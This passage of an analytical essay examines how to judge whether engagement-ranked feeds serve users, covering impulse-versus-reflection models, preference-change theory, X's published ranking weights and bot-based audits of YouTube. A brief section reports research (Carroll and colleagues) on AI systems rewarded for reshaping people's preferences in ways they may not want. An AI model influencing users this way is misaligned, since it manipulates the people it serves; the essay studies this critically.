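| Span (q) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Moreishness (p) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Items the reflective self wants | 10 | 2 |
| Items viewed | 11 | 11 |
| Utility | +9 | −7 |

Even after a million sessions from each user, the platform could not tell from session lengths which one was Ana. The length of a session depends on two random waiting times, one governed by q and the other by p, and swapping the values of q and p leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged.

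One objection to this example is that Beth should not appear in the logs, because her reflective self expects the visit to leave her worse off and would refuse it. She would appear only if the feed reached her without her choosing to open it, for instance through a video that a friend embedded in a message. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that users forecast their own sessions accurately on average, which would mean that a voluntary visit shows the user expects to gain something or at least break even. But if people underestimate how long they will stay, Beth may open the app every evening.

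The ambiguity remains when the platform tests a change on users who visit voluntarily. Suppose v̄ = 3, W = 1, and p and q are both 0.5, so that sessions average 3 items and yield a utility of 3. One change to the ranking raises q to 0.75, and another raises p to 0.75. In a test, either change would lengthen sessions to an average of 5 items, and users would keep coming. But raising q would increase utility to 7, while raising p would cut it to 1.

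### When longer sessions help

If a platform keeps the same v̄, W and q but makes its content steadily more moreish, raising p from 0 to 0.8, sessions grow from 2 items to 6 while the user's utility falls from 4 to 0. Beyond 0.8 the user quits entirely, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. A manager watching session length would see months of improvement before the user suddenly left.

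Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. Suppose each item's average value rises with moreishness, so that v̄ = 3 + 2p. Utility then climbs from 4 to a peak of 5 at p = 0.5, where sessions last 3 items, and falls to zero at about p = 0.88, where they last 9.5 items. Pushing for engagement therefore helps this user up to a point and then hurts her, while session length rises throughout.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging feed gives users less than the best feed available, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer with items of lower value. The second can happen without any impulse, as when a series of long instructional videos keeps someone watching although one short video would have answered her question. With p = 0, a short series with v̄ = 3 and q = 0.5 gives 2 items and a utility of 4, while a padded one with v̄ = 1.2 and q = 0.9 gives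 10 items and a utility of 2. So a feed that works well for compulsive users could still waste the time of users with perfect self-control.

In such models, maximising engagement gives users close to the best utility available if nothing the platform can show is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Much of the dispute between defenders and critics of engagement ranking is therefore about how moreish the available content is and how much its value varies, which are empirical questions. The answers may differ between people, since some find nuts as hard to resist as others find chips.

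The number of options on a page also affects engagement and welfare. When a platform offers several videos to choose from, any of the thumbnails may tempt the user's impulsive self. If each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. More options also let the reflective self pick something better. In the examples that Kleinberg and colleagues computed, engagement tended to peak at a higher number of options than was best for users, but they also constructed a case in which it peaked at a lower number.

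### Evidence that can separate the cases

A short survey after each session could distinguish Ana from Beth. After a one-item session, each has gained 1 on average, but after eleven items Ana has gained about 8.5 and Beth has lost about 6.5. The platform could check whether reported satisfaction rises or falls as sessions get longer. It could also ask how long people wanted to stay, since Ana wanted 10 items and Beth wanted 2. Both methods assume that the answers reflect the reflective self's utility, at least roughly. Even then, Kleinberg and colleagues warn against making the reduction of unwanted time a goal in itself, because unwanted time would also fall to zero if nobody used the platform.

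A platform can also learn from how users respond to suggested breaks. A user who is still interested will carry on. If only her impulsive self was keeping her there, the break gives her reflective self a chance to leave, so many departures straight after breaks suggest moreish content. Autoplay should have the opposite effect. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip far more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that these inferences depend on the designer's idea of how breaks and autoplay affect people, which cannot be derived from the data alone.

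The number of visitors is also informative, because people differ in what else they could be doing. If a change lengthens sessions but drives some people away, the likely cause is moreishness. The change has probably made the feed more useful if session length and visitor numbers both rise.

*Recommendation and Temptation* (2024), by Anwar and co-authors, distinguishes an item's lasting benefit to the user ("enrichment") from its immediate appeal ("temptation"). Both affect what people choose, so choices alone cannot reveal enrichment. The paper proposes using explicit feedback, such as ratings, alongside choices. This requires people to rate items by enrichment rather than temptation, which seems plausible for a documentary but less so for something they have just binge-watched.

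Each of these methods also requires a decision about which self's preferences count. Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual preferences. Someone who thinks her reflective self is too restrictive, and that her best evenings were unplanned, could reasonably object. No amount of session data would show that she was wrong, because her objection is about what welfare is, not how to measure it.

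### Return visits as a signal of utility

People may scroll on impulse but decide more carefully whether to come back next week. *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), by Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta's research laboratory FAIR, therefore uses a user's return visits, rather than how long she stays, to infer what benefits her. It criticises the earlier model of visiting as too crude, because that model has users either come or stay away, whereas real users come more or less often.

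In their model each past visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [ α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − t′)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − t′)) ]

Here λ(t) is the rate of visits at time t, μ is a background rate, and the sum runs over earlier visits at times t′. Each visit directly triggers α₁ further visits through impulse and α₂ through utility, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The β terms set how fast each effect fades.

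The crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster than utility, so β₁ is larger than β₂. Agarwal and colleagues mostly use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1 in their experiments. If α₁ and α₂ are equal, the impulsive pull is four times the useful one immediately after a visit, but only a fifth of it one unit of time later. A burst of quick returns therefore suggests impulse, and a lasting rise in visits suggests utility. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, both pulls can be recovered from the timing and content of visits.

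The proof relies on two conditions that real feeds may not meet. The user must have seen a wide enough variety of items, and what the platform shows her must not depend on when she visited before. A feed that reranks posts after every session based on recent activity is unlikely to meet the second condition.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data they generated from the same model. It recovered the user's two sets of tastes well when their fading rates were far apart, and very badly when the rates were equal. Choosing items by the recovered utility gave the user the most utility possible in the set-up. Choosing them by a mixture of impulse and utility, which stood in for engagement, gave roughly half as much, even when impulse and utility were only slightly opposed. These tests show that the method works if the model is true, but they don't show that people behave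 like the model.

The mathematics separates a fast-fading pull from a slow-fading one, but calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption. Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave out long-term addiction, in which someone's visits may have little to do with their experience of the platform. A person who has checked a feed compulsively every morning for years would therefore look well served, while someone who learned how to mend a tap from one video and had no reason to return would look badly served.

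Agarwal and colleagues reply that other research finds a positive correlation between utility and long-term retention, so return visits should at least tend to rise with utility when averaged over many users. This defence is reasonable for a platform choosing between two rankings, but weaker for an auditor worried about the heaviest users, whose use is most likely to be habitual. Platforms can also optimise for return visits directly. Agarwal and colleagues note that a platform could raise its number of daily users with sessions so gratifying that people keep coming back on impulse alone.

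A fall in visits is also ambiguous. In an earlier model, from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), a user's rate of use rises when her utility from an item exceeds a threshold and otherwise falls. This rate would grow without limit if every recommendation were good, so the model adds a level of interest that declines with extended use. Someone who visits less often may be getting worse recommendations, or she may have had enough for now.

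### How far ahead a user must look

Users also try to train their feeds, for example by scrolling past something they would enjoy because they don't want many more like it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, examines when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and their impulsive self determines how long they engage. The system learns from the user's decisions to engage and tries to maximise total engagement.

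One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. The singer's songs keep her listening for longer, so the system prefers to play them. She can refuse them, which signals what she wants, but each refusal costs her some enjoyment now. If r(b) is her reward from calm music and r(a) her smaller reward from the singer, she refuses only if she looks ahead further than

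r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

With rewards of 10 and 8, the user must plan more than 5 recommendations ahead. The threshold rises to 10 with rewards of 10 and 9, and falls to 1.25 with rewards of 10 and 2. Refusing something nearly as good as what she wants takes the most foresight, because she gives up a lot now for a small improvement later.

The threshold applies when listeners with other tastes are numerous enough to determine what the system plays by default. If enough of the audience is like the worker, she can steer the system however short-sighted she is. Otherwise, a short-sighted worker accepts every song by the singer, just as a devoted fan would, although she would be better off with calm music. Her reflective self made each of those decisions, so evidence that users choose deliberately does not show that the feed gives them what they most want, because their choices also depend on what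 they think the system will do next.

Shirali's remedy is a small, costly signal, such as a button the listener can click to show disinterest while still listening. If the singer's songs hold her for twice as long as calm music, the rewards are 10 and 8, and clicking lowers her reward by 1, the required horizon drops from 5 to 3.5. An auditor should directly test how burdensome the button is and how it affects later recommendations. That effect is assumed in the model, because the system is given each user type's behaviour and responds optimally. The model also assumes that she knows her own rewards and that her interests stay fixed during a session.

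### When the feed changes what people want

All these models assume that the user's preferences stay fixed, at least for the period they describe. If a recommender changes those preferences, even an auditor who knew them perfectly at every point in time would still have to decide which ones to use.

Suppose a user would give a month of cooking videos 6 points and a month of political arguments 2. The platform shows her the arguments, and after two months her tastes have changed: she would now give cooking 3 and arguments 8. The feed is 4 points a month worse than cooking by her earlier preferences and 5 points better by her later ones. If an auditor scores each month by the preferences she had at the time, a year of arguments scores 84 points and a year of cooking would have scored 72. This method rewards the platform for making her easier to please, even though it seems fair to both her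 earlier and later selves.

Micah Carroll and colleagues examine this choice in a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, a system's actions can change the reward function a person uses to evaluate outcomes. They show that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing people in ways they may not want. They compare eight ways of defining success when preferences change, and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious.

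An auditor who judges a system by the user's earlier preferences protects the cooking enthusiast, but she would also have to condemn a service that taught someone to love opera. If she judges by later preferences, she would approve almost any change that fully alters what the user wants. She could use the preferences the user would have developed without the system, but that again requires a baseline. She could also require a change to be acceptable under every set of preferences involved. That would rule out the move to political arguments, but also the opera if it bored the user at first.

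Unanimity between the user's earlier and later standards is more useful for comparing feeds than for giving permission. Suppose the platform could have shown music videos, which the user would have rated at 7 before her tastes changed and 9 afterwards. Music beats arguments by both standards, so the auditor can say that the platform chose the worse of those two feeds without deciding whether the earlier or later tastes should count for more. The auditor cannot rank cooking against arguments in this way, because the two standards disagree about them.

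### Ranking options without a single utility function

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a general version of this approach in their 2009 article *Beyond Revealed Preference*. They start from choices, without assuming that a consistent utility function lies behind them. A choice situation includes the available options and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or which option is the default. Roughly, option x ranks above option y if, under all the conditions that count, the person never picks y when x is available. If she sometimes picks x and sometimes y, the two may remain unranked.

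A user is choosing between a book, twenty minutes on a feed and an unlimited session on it. When she plans her evening at breakfast, she prefers twenty minutes to the book and the book to the unlimited session. When she chooses in the evening with the app already open, she prefers the unlimited session to twenty minutes, and twenty minutes to the book. She prefers the short session to the book both times, so it ranks higher. The unlimited session is unranked against the other two because her preference changes between breakfast and evening. An auditor could say that replacing the short session with the book would make the user worse off, but not whether replacing either with the unlimited session would make her better or worse off.

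Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood what she was choosing. If this user thought that autoplay would stop after one video, the analyst can discard her evening choice and keep her breakfast ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues in effect discard every choice the impulsive self makes. Discarding more choices gives a more complete ranking, but each exclusion needs a justification. Later regret is a weak justification on its own, because it may also depend on the time of day.

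Critics can fairly complain that this approach gives the least guidance on the most disputed cases, where a user's choices conflict. A user whose choices never conflicted would hardly need an auditor. I still think this limit is an advantage, because it shows the auditor which verdicts her evidence supports and which come from her own view of welfare. The approach also gives another reason why engagement logs are weak evidence, since nearly all the choices they record were made inside the feed, and comparing conditions requires some made elsewhere.

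### Simulations in which the modeller knows the answer

A researcher who simulates users can define welfare and then measure how different recommenders affect it. She can also see what would have happened without a recommendation, which Uğurel and Yabe give as a reason for testing their travel recommender on simulated people.

Carvalho (2022), in *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem*, built a toy model of a society. Its members either cooperate or cheat in a game with each of their contacts, and over time they copy the behaviour of more successful contacts. When a contact cheats, a member may try to replace them, and the recommender suggests someone new. Carvalho measured engagement by the number of replacements, and social welfare by the share of members cooperating at the end. He trained some recommenders to maximise engagement and others to maximise cooperation.

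The two goals conflict because people look for new contacts only when the old ones cheat, so a recommender that introduces them to more cheats will get more requests. Engagement maximisers left cooperation low in societies of 10, 100 and 500 members. In societies of 30, the best of them ended with about half the members cooperating, a high share compared with the simple rules Carvalho also tried. He concludes that engagement maximisers generally did worse than recommenders trained for cooperation, but not always.

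He also simulated societies of 1,000 members, which were too large for training, so he used simple rules instead of trained systems. One rule suggested random members, to represent engagement maximisation, and the other suggested random cooperators, to represent the aligned alternative. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

| Source of new contacts | Members cooperating at the end | Contacts replaced |
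|---|---|---|
| Contacts of contacts, no recommender | 0% | 33,934 |
| Engagement rule | 6% | 71,487 |
| Aligned rule | 52% | 34,542 |
| Aligned rule starting with 10% of members, engagement rule with 90% | 47% | 417,636 |

The engagement rule did far worse than the aligned rule but slightly better than no recommender, so whether it harmed this society depends on which of the two is the baseline. In the last row, the aligned rule spread to just over half the members, and engagement was by far the highest even though cooperation was nearly the best. Perhaps that society took longer to settle and so had more time to replace contacts. An auditor who assumed that more engagement always meant less welfare would have misjudged that society.

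The simulation shows that a simple mechanism can cause the conflict, and that the conflict need not arise in every setting. It cannot be used to estimate how common the conflict is on real platforms. Carvalho chose the share of cooperators as the measure of welfare, and nobody in his single-recommender societies could stop using a bad recommender, as he acknowledges.

### An audit with the wrong weights

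Suppose a platform replaces engagement with a score for harm. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) explores what could happen next, modelling competing AI agents as two genies in a village. One genie seeks approval and tries to leave each villager believing that the wish came true. The other gives each possible response to a wish a harm score and picks the response with the lowest. Lewis-Sandy calls this scoring an audit, but the genie does it internally, with no outside examiner.

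The rule adds up four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit), using a fixed weight for each. Because the options always include refusing the wish and granting it as asked, the chosen response never scores worse than either. This guarantee holds only under the genie's own weights, so the response can still be worse for the village. For example, suppose the genie gives aggression a weight of 1 and deceit a weight of 0.1, and its response removes 2 units of aggression but adds 5 of deceit compared with granting the wish as asked. Total harm falls by 1.5 under the genie's weights, but rises by 3 if the villagers give both harms a weight of 1.

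The genie and the villagers in this example agree that both harms are bad, but Lewis-Sandy shows that such broad agreement is not enough to protect the village. He treats each set of weights, and the average change in harms, as a direction in space. The village is sure to be no worse off if the angle between the two sets of weights, plus the angle between the genie's weights and the change, is at most 90 degrees. Here the angles are about 39 and 74 degrees, so their sum exceeds that limit. A small error in the weights can therefore matter a great deal if the agent's improvements come mainly at the expense of something it undervalues.

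Competition may not correct the error. In the model, once enough villagers have adopted the harm-minimising genie, the rest will very probably follow, and the village does not go back. If the genie's weights are wrong, the villagers are stuck with an agent that makes them worse off. The change can help them if the weights match their values, but it may also lock in harms that appear only after everyone has switched. These results depend on strong assumptions, including that villagers can recognise in hindsight when a wish went wrong, that they tell one another, and that their shared record of harm never shrinks.

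For a recommender, the corresponding mistake would be to fix a "user wellbeing" score in advance with the wrong weights, then optimise it faithfully. Lewis-Sandy says that the community's weights have to come from surveys, deliberation or revealed preference. A platform that takes them from revealed preference in its own logs again has to work out whether each long session was Ana's or Beth's.

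## Platform statements and published code: the stated goal against the ranking weights

Elon Musk has said that X should maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time that people spend on the app and don't later regret. By choosing that phrase, he accepted that a long session can be a bad one, as it was for Beth. X has also published parts of its ranking code, the only major social network to do so, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Outsiders can therefore compare Musk's stated goal for the feed with what X's engineers built it to maximise.

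### What the goal would require

To rank posts by this goal, X would need to forecast how long a user will look at each post and whether she will regret it. Let T be the number of seconds she spends on the post, and let R be 1 if she regrets them and 0 if she doesn't. The expected number of unregretted seconds from showing post p to user u is

E[T × (1 − R) | u, p].

Suppose a user will watch a video for 100 seconds, with a 30% chance of regretting that time. The video offers an expected 70 unregretted seconds, so it should rank above a 40-second video that she is certain not to regret. If the chance of regret is 70%, the longer video offers only 30 expected unregretted seconds and should rank below the shorter one.

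The app can log how long a user spends viewing, but her regret often comes later, perhaps after she has put the phone down, and leaves no record unless someone asks her. She may also regret the whole evening without regretting any particular post, and a forecast of regret for each post would miss that.

### The code releases of 2026

Twitter first published parts of its ranking code on 31 March 2023. Two days later, *Elon Musk's open-source Twitter code is 'completely dishonest' and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) reported critics' complaints that the code lacked vital data. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found key parameters and model weights missing or abstracted, although an accompanying file listed the weights in the ranking formula. Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* said in January 2026 that the company had never updated this code, but *Reference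 & Glossary*, an online guide to it, lists a second release in September 2025.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised new code within seven days and a new release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. PPC Land (2026) reported that X published the code on 20 January. X disclosed the weighted-sum formula and fifteen predicted actions, four of which count against a post, but said it had withheld the weights "for security reasons". skills.sh's *X Algorithm Scoring* quotes the function that computes the score, which multiplies the predicted probability of a like by FAVORITE_WEIGHT, a constant whose value X did not disclose.

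Three researchers explained to Engadget why the release was too little for an audit. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called it "redacted" and said it gave the false impression that outsiders could use it for oversight. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, noted that X had released the code for running the model but not the model itself. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may be biased whatever else its designers do. Without the weights, an auditor could tell that X penalised posts a user was likely to report, but not whether the penalty was ever large enough to matter.

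X's next large release came on 15 May, about sixteen weeks after the first, and added a version of the ranking process that outsiders could run from start to finish. The release still omitted the exact weights, various thresholds and some components, according to Glitchwire.

On 13 August, X also released the weights, the code for filtering posts and detecting spam, and the code that trains and runs Phoenix, the model that predicts users' actions. The new codebase is 10 to 15 times the size of the old one, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker outside the company. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X let outside specialists review the code before its release.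 X withheld the systems that use Grok, a language model, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, because it feared that spammers would exploit them. An anonymous guide, *What's missing*, also lists as missing Phoenix's trained parameters, the advertising auction and several cut-offs that X had replaced with 9.99.

The August release therefore dealt with the complaint about weights but not with Lazzaroni's complaint about the model. X supplied artificial data and small configurations for experiments, so an auditor can run the code on invented users but can't reproduce the probabilities that X's own model assigns to real users.

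Several Slashdot readers also pointed out that nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs the code it publishes. X launched a pilot tool, "Under the Hood", that lets some users download a summary of the labels restricting their accounts or posts. They can use it to check part of the filtering, but not the order of their feeds.

### Reading the August weights

Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), gives the fullest list of the August weights. The main figures match those in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, and, after rounding, those in Business Insider's reading as summarised by Social Media Today. The viewing-time figure below comes from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*.

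| Predicted action | Weight on 13 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes or sends by direct message | 5 each |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 |
| Opens an external link | 0.2 |
| Each predicted second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Marks "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
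| Reports the post | −234 |

The weights apply to one viewer's predicted actions, not to a count of actions already taken. X's developers explained this in a comment added to the code on 14 August, after people had divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels out 468 likes. The developers also said that the probability of a report is on average more than a thousand times lower than that of a like.

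Their figure makes the penalty look much milder. If the average probability of a like is P, the like term adds 0.5P to the average score. The average probability of a report is below P/1000, so the report term subtracts less than 0.234P, which is less than half of what the like term adds. The report term can still push a post far down the ranking for a viewer who is unusually likely to report it.

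The weights are a poor guide to what X values. A weight may be large because the company cares about the action, or because the action is so rare that a small weight would have no effect. The weight on copied links is 40 times the weight on likes, probably for both reasons. An auditor would need the average predicted probability of each action to work out how much each reason contributes.

### Stand-ins for regret

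None of the published weights applies to a prediction of regret. The nearest substitutes are the four negative actions: "not interested", mute, block and report. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight on negative feedback in the 2023 formula, because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time telling the system what they didn't want. Antipov reports that X counts a negative action for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, which excludes complaints from people who opened it another way, such as through a link in a group chat.

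But a user can regret an evening without pressing any of these buttons. Someone who spends two hours following a quarrel and feels dreadful afterwards may have found every post in it interesting. People can also press the buttons without regretting the time they spent, as when they tap "not interested" after one second, mute an account to avoid football scores, or report a post because it breaks the rules. X could test whether the buttons track regret by asking a sample of users what they regret and comparing the answers with its predictions.

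X may already ask users a question of this kind. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions that a survey sometimes appears in the twelfth position of the feed, but it does not mention any weight on the answers. If staff use the survey only to monitor the feed, it is not part of the written objective.

Viewing time raises a post's score even if the user regrets watching. The 100-second video adds 0.4 to the score whether the chance of regret is 30% or 70%. Under Musk's stated goal, its value should fall from 70 seconds to 30 as that chance rises.

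Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced two changes concerning viewing time in October 2026. One is a model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and the other searches for posts they will read to the end. He also shared a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were reaching new highs almost every day. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that nobody had independently verified the figures and that X had not disclosed how much influence the new models would have. It added that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

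A better forecast of viewing time is half of what the goal requires. On its own, it could make matters worse, because if people tend to regret the posts they view longest, more accurate forecasts will lead the system to show them more of those posts. The chart has the same weakness because it also counts seconds that people regret.

X's engineers have at least experimented with the idea that popular content can be bad. The X user ThePeterMick, who reads each release with the help of an AI system, described one such feature in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (2026), a thread from early December. The feature would take 70% off the score of a stranger's post whose reposts exceeded 7% of its likes, or whose links people clicked unusually often. The code's name for this quality is "negativity", though the feature still infers it from engagement. X had not switched the feature on when the thread was posted.

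### Two posts and one weight

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of weights. Suppose a user could see either of two posts, and the model's predictions for them differ in only three respects. The probabilities are invented, but the weights on likes and "not interested" are from August.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.05 |
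| Probability of "not interested" | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Score with a reply weight of 5 | 0.0568 | 0.1736 |
| Score with a reply weight of 0.5 | 0.0118 | −0.0514 |

Post A's score in August would be 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 − 0.001 × 43.2 = 0.0568. Post B scores about three times as much, even though the user is a fifth as likely to like it and twice as likely to say that it doesn't interest her. If a reply counted for no more than a like, post A would rank higher. Post B ranks higher whenever the reply weight is above 2.08, and X's weight is 5.

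X adjusts these scores before it builds the feed. It maps negative totals to a narrow band just above zero without changing their order, so post B would still lose in the last row. It also reduces posts from accounts the user doesn't follow to 75% of their score, and a fourth post by the same author to about 34%. If post B were the fourth post by an author she doesn't follow, its score would fall from 0.1736 to about 0.045, and post A, from someone she follows, would rank above it.

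The August code also raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by people who follow the user and whom she follows back. This appears to be the change that Nikita Bier called a fifteenfold boost. If so, he described it wrongly, because the code adds 15 to the weight, which is a fourfold increase. If both posts get the bonus, post A scores 0.2068 and post B scores 0.9236.

The code alone is not enough to judge which post should come first. Post B might be a neighbour asking how to fix a boiler or a politician baiting his opponents, and 5% of users would reply in either case. Applying Musk's goal could give an answer, but it requires information that the formula lacks. If the user would spend a minute on each post, with a 10% chance of regretting post A and a 50% chance of regretting post B, the expected unregretted seconds are 54 for post A and 30 for post B, so X was wrong to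 rank post B first. If those two chances were swapped, X's ranking would be correct.

According to ThePeterMick, X added labels in November for posts that push people to reply, and its documentation states that predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking. With that label and the August weights, post B would score −0.0764 and lose. ThePeterMick could not confirm that the rule was live, because the final switch is missing from the public code. The rule still depends on an automated spam check's judgement of the post, not on whether anyone regretted replying.

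### Changes of goal at Facebook and YouTube

Other companies have changed their ranking to fit a better-sounding goal. Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" metric rewarded comments, emoji reactions and reshares. Drawing on internal documents that reached the press in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported that company researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage. The Washington Post reported that Facebook had counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times as much as a like. Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material, and in 2020 the company cut the weight of the angry face to zero.

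An outsider could not have learned about that weight from the 2018 announcement alone. Someone who knew only the weight might have suspected trouble but could not have shown that publishers were changing what they wrote. Staff learned this by studying behaviour on the platform, and the documents were valuable mainly because they contained those studies.

YouTube tried to measure satisfaction more directly. It moved from counting clicks to counting watch time in 2012, then began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering, wrote that the company counts time as "valued" only when the viewer gives four or five stars. Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the ratings everyone else would have given. This is close to the calculation needed to measure "unregretted user-seconds", with a low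 rating in place of regret.

YouTube says its ranking includes a direct measure of user satisfaction but has not published that measure's weight. X has published its ranking weights, and its formula includes no such measure. An auditor therefore has firmer evidence for criticising X, although YouTube's feed may well match YouTube's stated goal better than X's feed matches X's. Judging companies only by what they publish would give other companies a reason to publish less.

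### From a gap to a verdict

For X, the documents show that the owner's goal includes regret and that the ranking formula published in August does not predict it. This gap between the stated goal and the written objective is a solid finding that needs no theory of welfare. But a feed can serve a goal that does not appear in its formula. Perhaps people rarely regret posts that they share with friends. If so, ranking by copied links and penalising "not interested" might produce more unregretted time than a clumsy attempt to predict regret directly. Testing this would require measuring regret under this ranking and under another.

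The documents also can't show that the stated goal is worth pursuing. Unregretted time counts in full even if the user had something better to do. A storm warning that takes four seconds to read counts for less than a mildly amusing video that takes sixty, provided the user regrets neither. X gains nothing on this measure by helping people finish and leave. The goal is still better than most of its kind in that it could be tested. Meta, by contrast, says Facebook aims to show people posts from the people, interests and ideas they "find valuable", and it would be hard to name a feed that clearly failed to do so.

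### Audits and retuned weights

Any finding about the weights needs a date. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to X's older code, says the company could set each weight anywhere from −10,000 to 10,000 without deploying new code. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, updated in June 2026, warns that the system's models and their inputs "change frequently".

ThePeterMick's thread traces the weight on "not interested" through four revisions in under four months:

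| Date in 2026 | Weight on "not interested" |
|---|---|
| August | −43.2 |
| Late September | −47.52 |
| Mid-October | −52.272 |
| Early November | −53.07 |
| Start of December | −55.72 |

The first two increases were exactly 10% and the last was 5%. These round steps suggest that staff were raising the penalty by judgement, not setting it to match a measured amount of regret. Only the ratios between weights affect the order of posts, so ThePeterMick's conclusion that "not interested" now penalises a post more is true relative to copied links, whose weight was still 20, but not relative to likes. The weight on likes had risen faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from 86.4 times that weight to 78.7 times. An auditor who tracked only the penalty would have missed this fall.

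Articles also keep repeating old weights. The 2023 weights that Social Media Today listed made a reply worth 13.5 reposts, while NYU's researchers had put it at 27. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted at the time that the company had already updated the file once, which may explain the difference. Engadget repeated the figure of 27 in February 2026, and Glitchwire was still discussing 13.5 in May. In August, a reply was worth 5 reposts. An audit that took its weights from a recent article could have used numbers three years out of date.

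An auditor who takes four months to collect data, check it and publish will often describe a system that no longer exists. Saving a dated copy of the code helps, because others can reproduce her result and see what has changed since. She can also report the range of weights over which a finding holds. In the two-post example, under the August weights, post B ranks first whenever the reply weight is above 2.08. With the December weights on likes and "not interested", that threshold rises to 2.81. The basic reply weight was apparently still 5, since the thread gives 20 for replies to mutual followers, so the order of the two posts stayed the same through all four revisions. This check covers only the weights. The probabilities can also change if X retrains Phoenix, and nobody outside the company has the trained model needed to recalculate them.

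## Automated test accounts: what a feed does relative to a baseline

Nobody outside X has the trained model that ranks its posts, but anyone with an account can see the feed it produces. An auditor can therefore open accounts, control what they do and record what the platform shows them. Researchers call these accounts sock puppets. This black-box method requires no access to the code, and the recordings also capture things the code can't reveal, such as what people posted that week.

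The recordings are hard to interpret. If an account that watches conservative videos receives more of them, the recommender may be promoting conservative politics or responding to the account's apparent preferences. Conservative videos may also just be common on the platform. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor has to compare the feed with another one while holding as much else constant as possible.

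### From scripted viewers to counterfactual bots

Most early audits of YouTube ignored personalisation, according to *Systematic review*, a survey of research on the site's recommendations and problematic content. Many used random walks, in which software starts from a chosen video and keeps following recommendations at random. Later auditors gave their accounts a viewing history. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an experiment with 360 bots, 60 in each of six political groups from far left to far right. Each bot had a new Google account and its own phone number, so that YouTube would treat it as a separate person.

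A scripted account may still behave unlike any real person. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* compared simulated browsers with real people. As one group of participants clicked through recommendations looking for anti-vaccine content, the share of pro-vaccine videos in their recommendations rose from about 22.5% to about 40%. The simulated browsers produced very different trends.

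*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) points out that even a realistic script does not show what a user would otherwise have watched. Suppose 30% of the videos watched by an account that accepts every recommendation are partisan. The recommender has increased this share only if it would otherwise have been below 30% for the same user.

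To estimate what the user would have watched, the study drew on the browsing records of 87,988 Americans. It used 125 viewing histories, 93 from people with far-right viewing habits and 32 from centrists. For each history, four bots watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all four. One bot then watched the real person's next 60 videos. The other three each followed a simple rule: take the top "up next" video, pick at random from the sidebar, or pick at random from the homepage.

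Hosseinmardi and colleagues subtract the partisanship of a rule-following bot's videos from that of the real person's videos, and call the difference the user's preference. On average, the real person's videos were more partisan than the bot's under all three rules. The difference was small for centrists and larger for people who watched more far-right content. They conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, moderated what people watch, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

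"Preference" is a loose name for this difference. The real people chose their videos on YouTube, with recommendations on the screen and perhaps after years of earlier ones. If the recommender had helped to form their tastes, its influence would be counted as their preference. The experiment is good evidence that a heavy viewer of far-right videos would have watched videos that were less partisan if she had let YouTube make her next 60 choices, but it can't show what she would have wanted if she had never used YouTube.

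### Language-model personas on X

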